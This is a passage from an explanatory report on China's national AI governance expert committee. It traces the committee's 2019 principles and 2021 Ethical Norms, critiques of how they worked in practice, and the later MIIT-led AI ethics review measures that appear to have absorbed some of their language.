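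The other text was a draft Joint Pledge on AI Industry Self-Discipline from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an association of universities and technology firms. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, led the alliance. The pledge's tenth article called for ethics reviews, norms of behaviour for practitioners and industry supervision. Gal thought these measures would bring much stronger oversight than other AI principles offered, if the pledge ever took effect. The industry ministry's side was therefore already promoting ethics reviews in 2019, though the committee's principles don't mention them.

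### What the principles changed

In June 2020, Xue told Dou that the principles had yielded results, that more AI companies had issued internal management policies based on them, and that the international community had recognised them. He also criticised how companies handled user data in the same interview, so even he didn't think the principles had solved the privacy problem.

Xue chaired the committee, so he was not a neutral judge, and Dou's report doesn't identify any of the companies. Some company codes can't have been based on the committee's work. Tencent, for example, published its principles in 2018, the year before the committee was founded. MERICS calls them the most detailed from any Chinese company.

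MERICS took a much less favourable view in 2021, finding a large gap between China's broad ethical principles and actual practice. Many firms had taken up AI ethics, but few had turned their commitments into concrete procedures, and it was unclear whether their declarations had changed how they developed products. Megvii, the facial-recognition company whose Yin Qi sat on the national committee, was one of the few to set up an internal ethics committee, but one of the international members listed for it said he had never joined.

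The analysts also point to a conflict that voluntary principles could hardly resolve. The government was often a major customer of the same companies, buying facial recognition and ethnic profiling tools for its security services. China's emerging data rules restricted what companies could collect but left the state almost free to use citizens' data for policing. MERICS gives angry consumers much of the credit where companies changed their privacy practices. For example, a visitor to a wildlife park in Hangzhou sued in 2019 over its facial-recognition gates and won.

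MERICS notes, however, that the gap between principle and practice isn't unique to China, and that MOST was pressing city governments to do more in the AI pilot zones. The principles were also never meant to work alone. Xue told the Washington meeting that China had started with governance principles as guidelines, then passed basic laws on data and cybersecurity, and then issued regulations as new technologies appeared. It is hard to know how much the principles contributed to the later laws and regulations, because the government had other reasons to regulate data.

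The sceptics have the better evidence on company behaviour. Xue himself now seems to want more than principles. In a speech translated in *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (Xue, 2026), he called for institutions that turn fairness, transparency and explainability into measurable and enforceable requirements, "rather than slogans that exist only at the level of principle".

### The Ethical Norms of 2021

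The committee's second text, the Ethical Norms, was more specific. MOST posted it on its website on 26 September 2021, a day after its release, with a note that the committee had done dedicated research and sought opinions. The text's stated aim was to build ethics into every stage of an AI system's life, in line with the 2017 plan and the 2019 principles.

The Norms open with six basic requirements: promote human well-being, promote fairness and justice, protect privacy and security, keep AI controllable and trustworthy, strengthen responsibility, and improve ethical literacy. Eighteen specific requirements follow, sorted by activity.

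| Activity | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 5 | officials must not misuse their power to infringe people's rights |
| Research and development | 4 | developers should strengthen ethics review when collecting data and developing algorithms |
| Supply | 4 | sellers must tell users that a product uses AI and give them an easy way to opt out |
| Use | 5 | users should report security flaws and gaps in regulation |

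Several of these go well beyond the 2019 text. People have the right to refuse an AI service, and to leave an interaction or stop a system's operation at any time. Suppliers should prepare emergency procedures and plans for compensating losses. The committee also declared that humans bear ultimate responsibility. This is an ethical answer to a question the State Council raised in 2017 about the "legal subject" of AI, but it doesn't settle which human is liable.

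Of the documents the committee wrote, the Norms are the closest to the code of conduct in the 2017 plan. They were arguably late, because the State Council wanted the first ethical norms by 2020, and the committee met that deadline only if the more general 2019 principles count as norms.

The Norms contain no penalties, but Article 23 gives the committee the continuing job of interpreting them and guiding their implementation. Article 24 invites government departments, companies and universities to write more detailed rules of their own.

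At least one local government took up that invitation. In December 2024 Chongqing's science and technology bureau issued a guide to ethics reviews that cites the Norms, along with national laws and regulations, as part of its basis. The guide covers the "management, research and development, supply and use" of AI, the same four categories the Norms use. The bureau instructed district authorities and other organisations to follow it. This is the clearest case found of the committee's work entering a government procedure.

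### A different ministry takes the lead

The committee's place in the government was never very strong. In early 2022 Sheehan saw three forces with very different amounts of bureaucratic power: MOST, the Cyberspace Administration, and the industry ministry's think tank, which developed tests and certificates for "trustworthy AI". A July 2023 Carnegie Endowment paper described the Cyberspace Administration as the clear leader so far, but said MOST's profile might rise after a recent reorganisation.

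That reorganisation began in March 2023 (translated in CSET's *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions*, 2023). The Communist Party created a Central Science and Technology Commission to take charge of science policy, with a restructured MOST as its executive body. The Party also abolished several older leading groups, including the science and technology reform group that the State Council had put in charge of the 2017 AI plan. CSET's summary describes MOST as weakened, but Naughton (2023) expected the ministry to keep a crucial role because its officials would staff the new commission's office.

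The plan put another expert body, the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, under the new commission's leadership. The plan's section on Party bodies doesn't mention the governance committee. The ethics commission's AI sub-committee drafted ethical guidelines for brain-computer interface research, which MOST published in February 2024. One might have expected the governance committee to do this sort of work.

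In September 2023 MOST and nine other bodies, with the new commission's approval, issued trial measures on ethics review for science and technology in general. Under the measures, organisations doing AI research in ethically sensitive areas had to set up review committees.

The industry ministry (MIIT) then led the work on rules specifically for AI. In August 2025, it published a draft with ten other bodies, including MOST, titled *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025). Ten departments adopted the final trial version on 20 March 2026, two weeks before its release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* (2026).

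Under the final measures, as translated by Geopolitechs, universities, companies and other organisations working on AI must set up ethics committees. A project leader submits a plan, a risk assessment and details of the algorithms and data, and the committee normally decides within 30 days. Outside experts must check the decision for three kinds of system: human-machine systems that significantly affect behaviour, emotions or health; systems that can sway public opinion; and highly autonomous systems that make decisions where safety or health is at risk. Authorities can punish violations under existing laws.

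Under the measures, MOST coordinates the supervision of science ethics as a whole, while the industry ministry and other departments are responsible for AI ethics. The industry ministry also interprets the measures with those departments, much as the committee interprets its own Norms. In May 2026 the industry ministry started piloting the reviews in selected provinces. The measures don't mention the governance committee or cite either of its texts.

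Some of the committee's language still seems to have made it into the measures. Five of their seven ethical principles repeat the list in the general measures of 2023. The two additions, protecting privacy and security and keeping AI controllable and trustworthy, correspond closely to two of the six basic requirements in the Ethical Norms. The opening article of the measures also has "fairness, justice, harmony, safety" in the same order as the first article of the Norms. The August 2025 draft also included "strengthening accountability", which resembles a third requirement. These phrases are common in Chinese policy writing, so the match could be a coincidence, but the drafters probably had the Norms to hand.

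### Is the committee still active?

No meeting, statement or new text of the committee since September 2021 has turned up. This doesn't prove that it has stopped work, because MOST gave it little publicity even at the start and an advisory body can advise in private. But generative AI and several rounds of new rules have arrived since then, and a working committee on AI governance would have had plenty to comment on.

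China also works on AI governance internationally through other, much higher-level channels. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reports that Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026) reports that Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang invited foreign business leaders and scholars to support the organisation in October 2026. Neither report mentions the committee.

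Its members remain prominent. Zeng co-chairs the AI committee of the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-backed international forum, and led a seminar there in September 2025 on a draft global framework for AI safety, China Daily (2025) reported. The biography printed with Xue's 2026 speech still lists him as chair of the national expert committee, but his institute's account of the Washington meeting identifies him and Zeng by their other posts. The biography suggests nobody has formally dissolved the committee or replaced him, but it isn't evidence that the committee meets.
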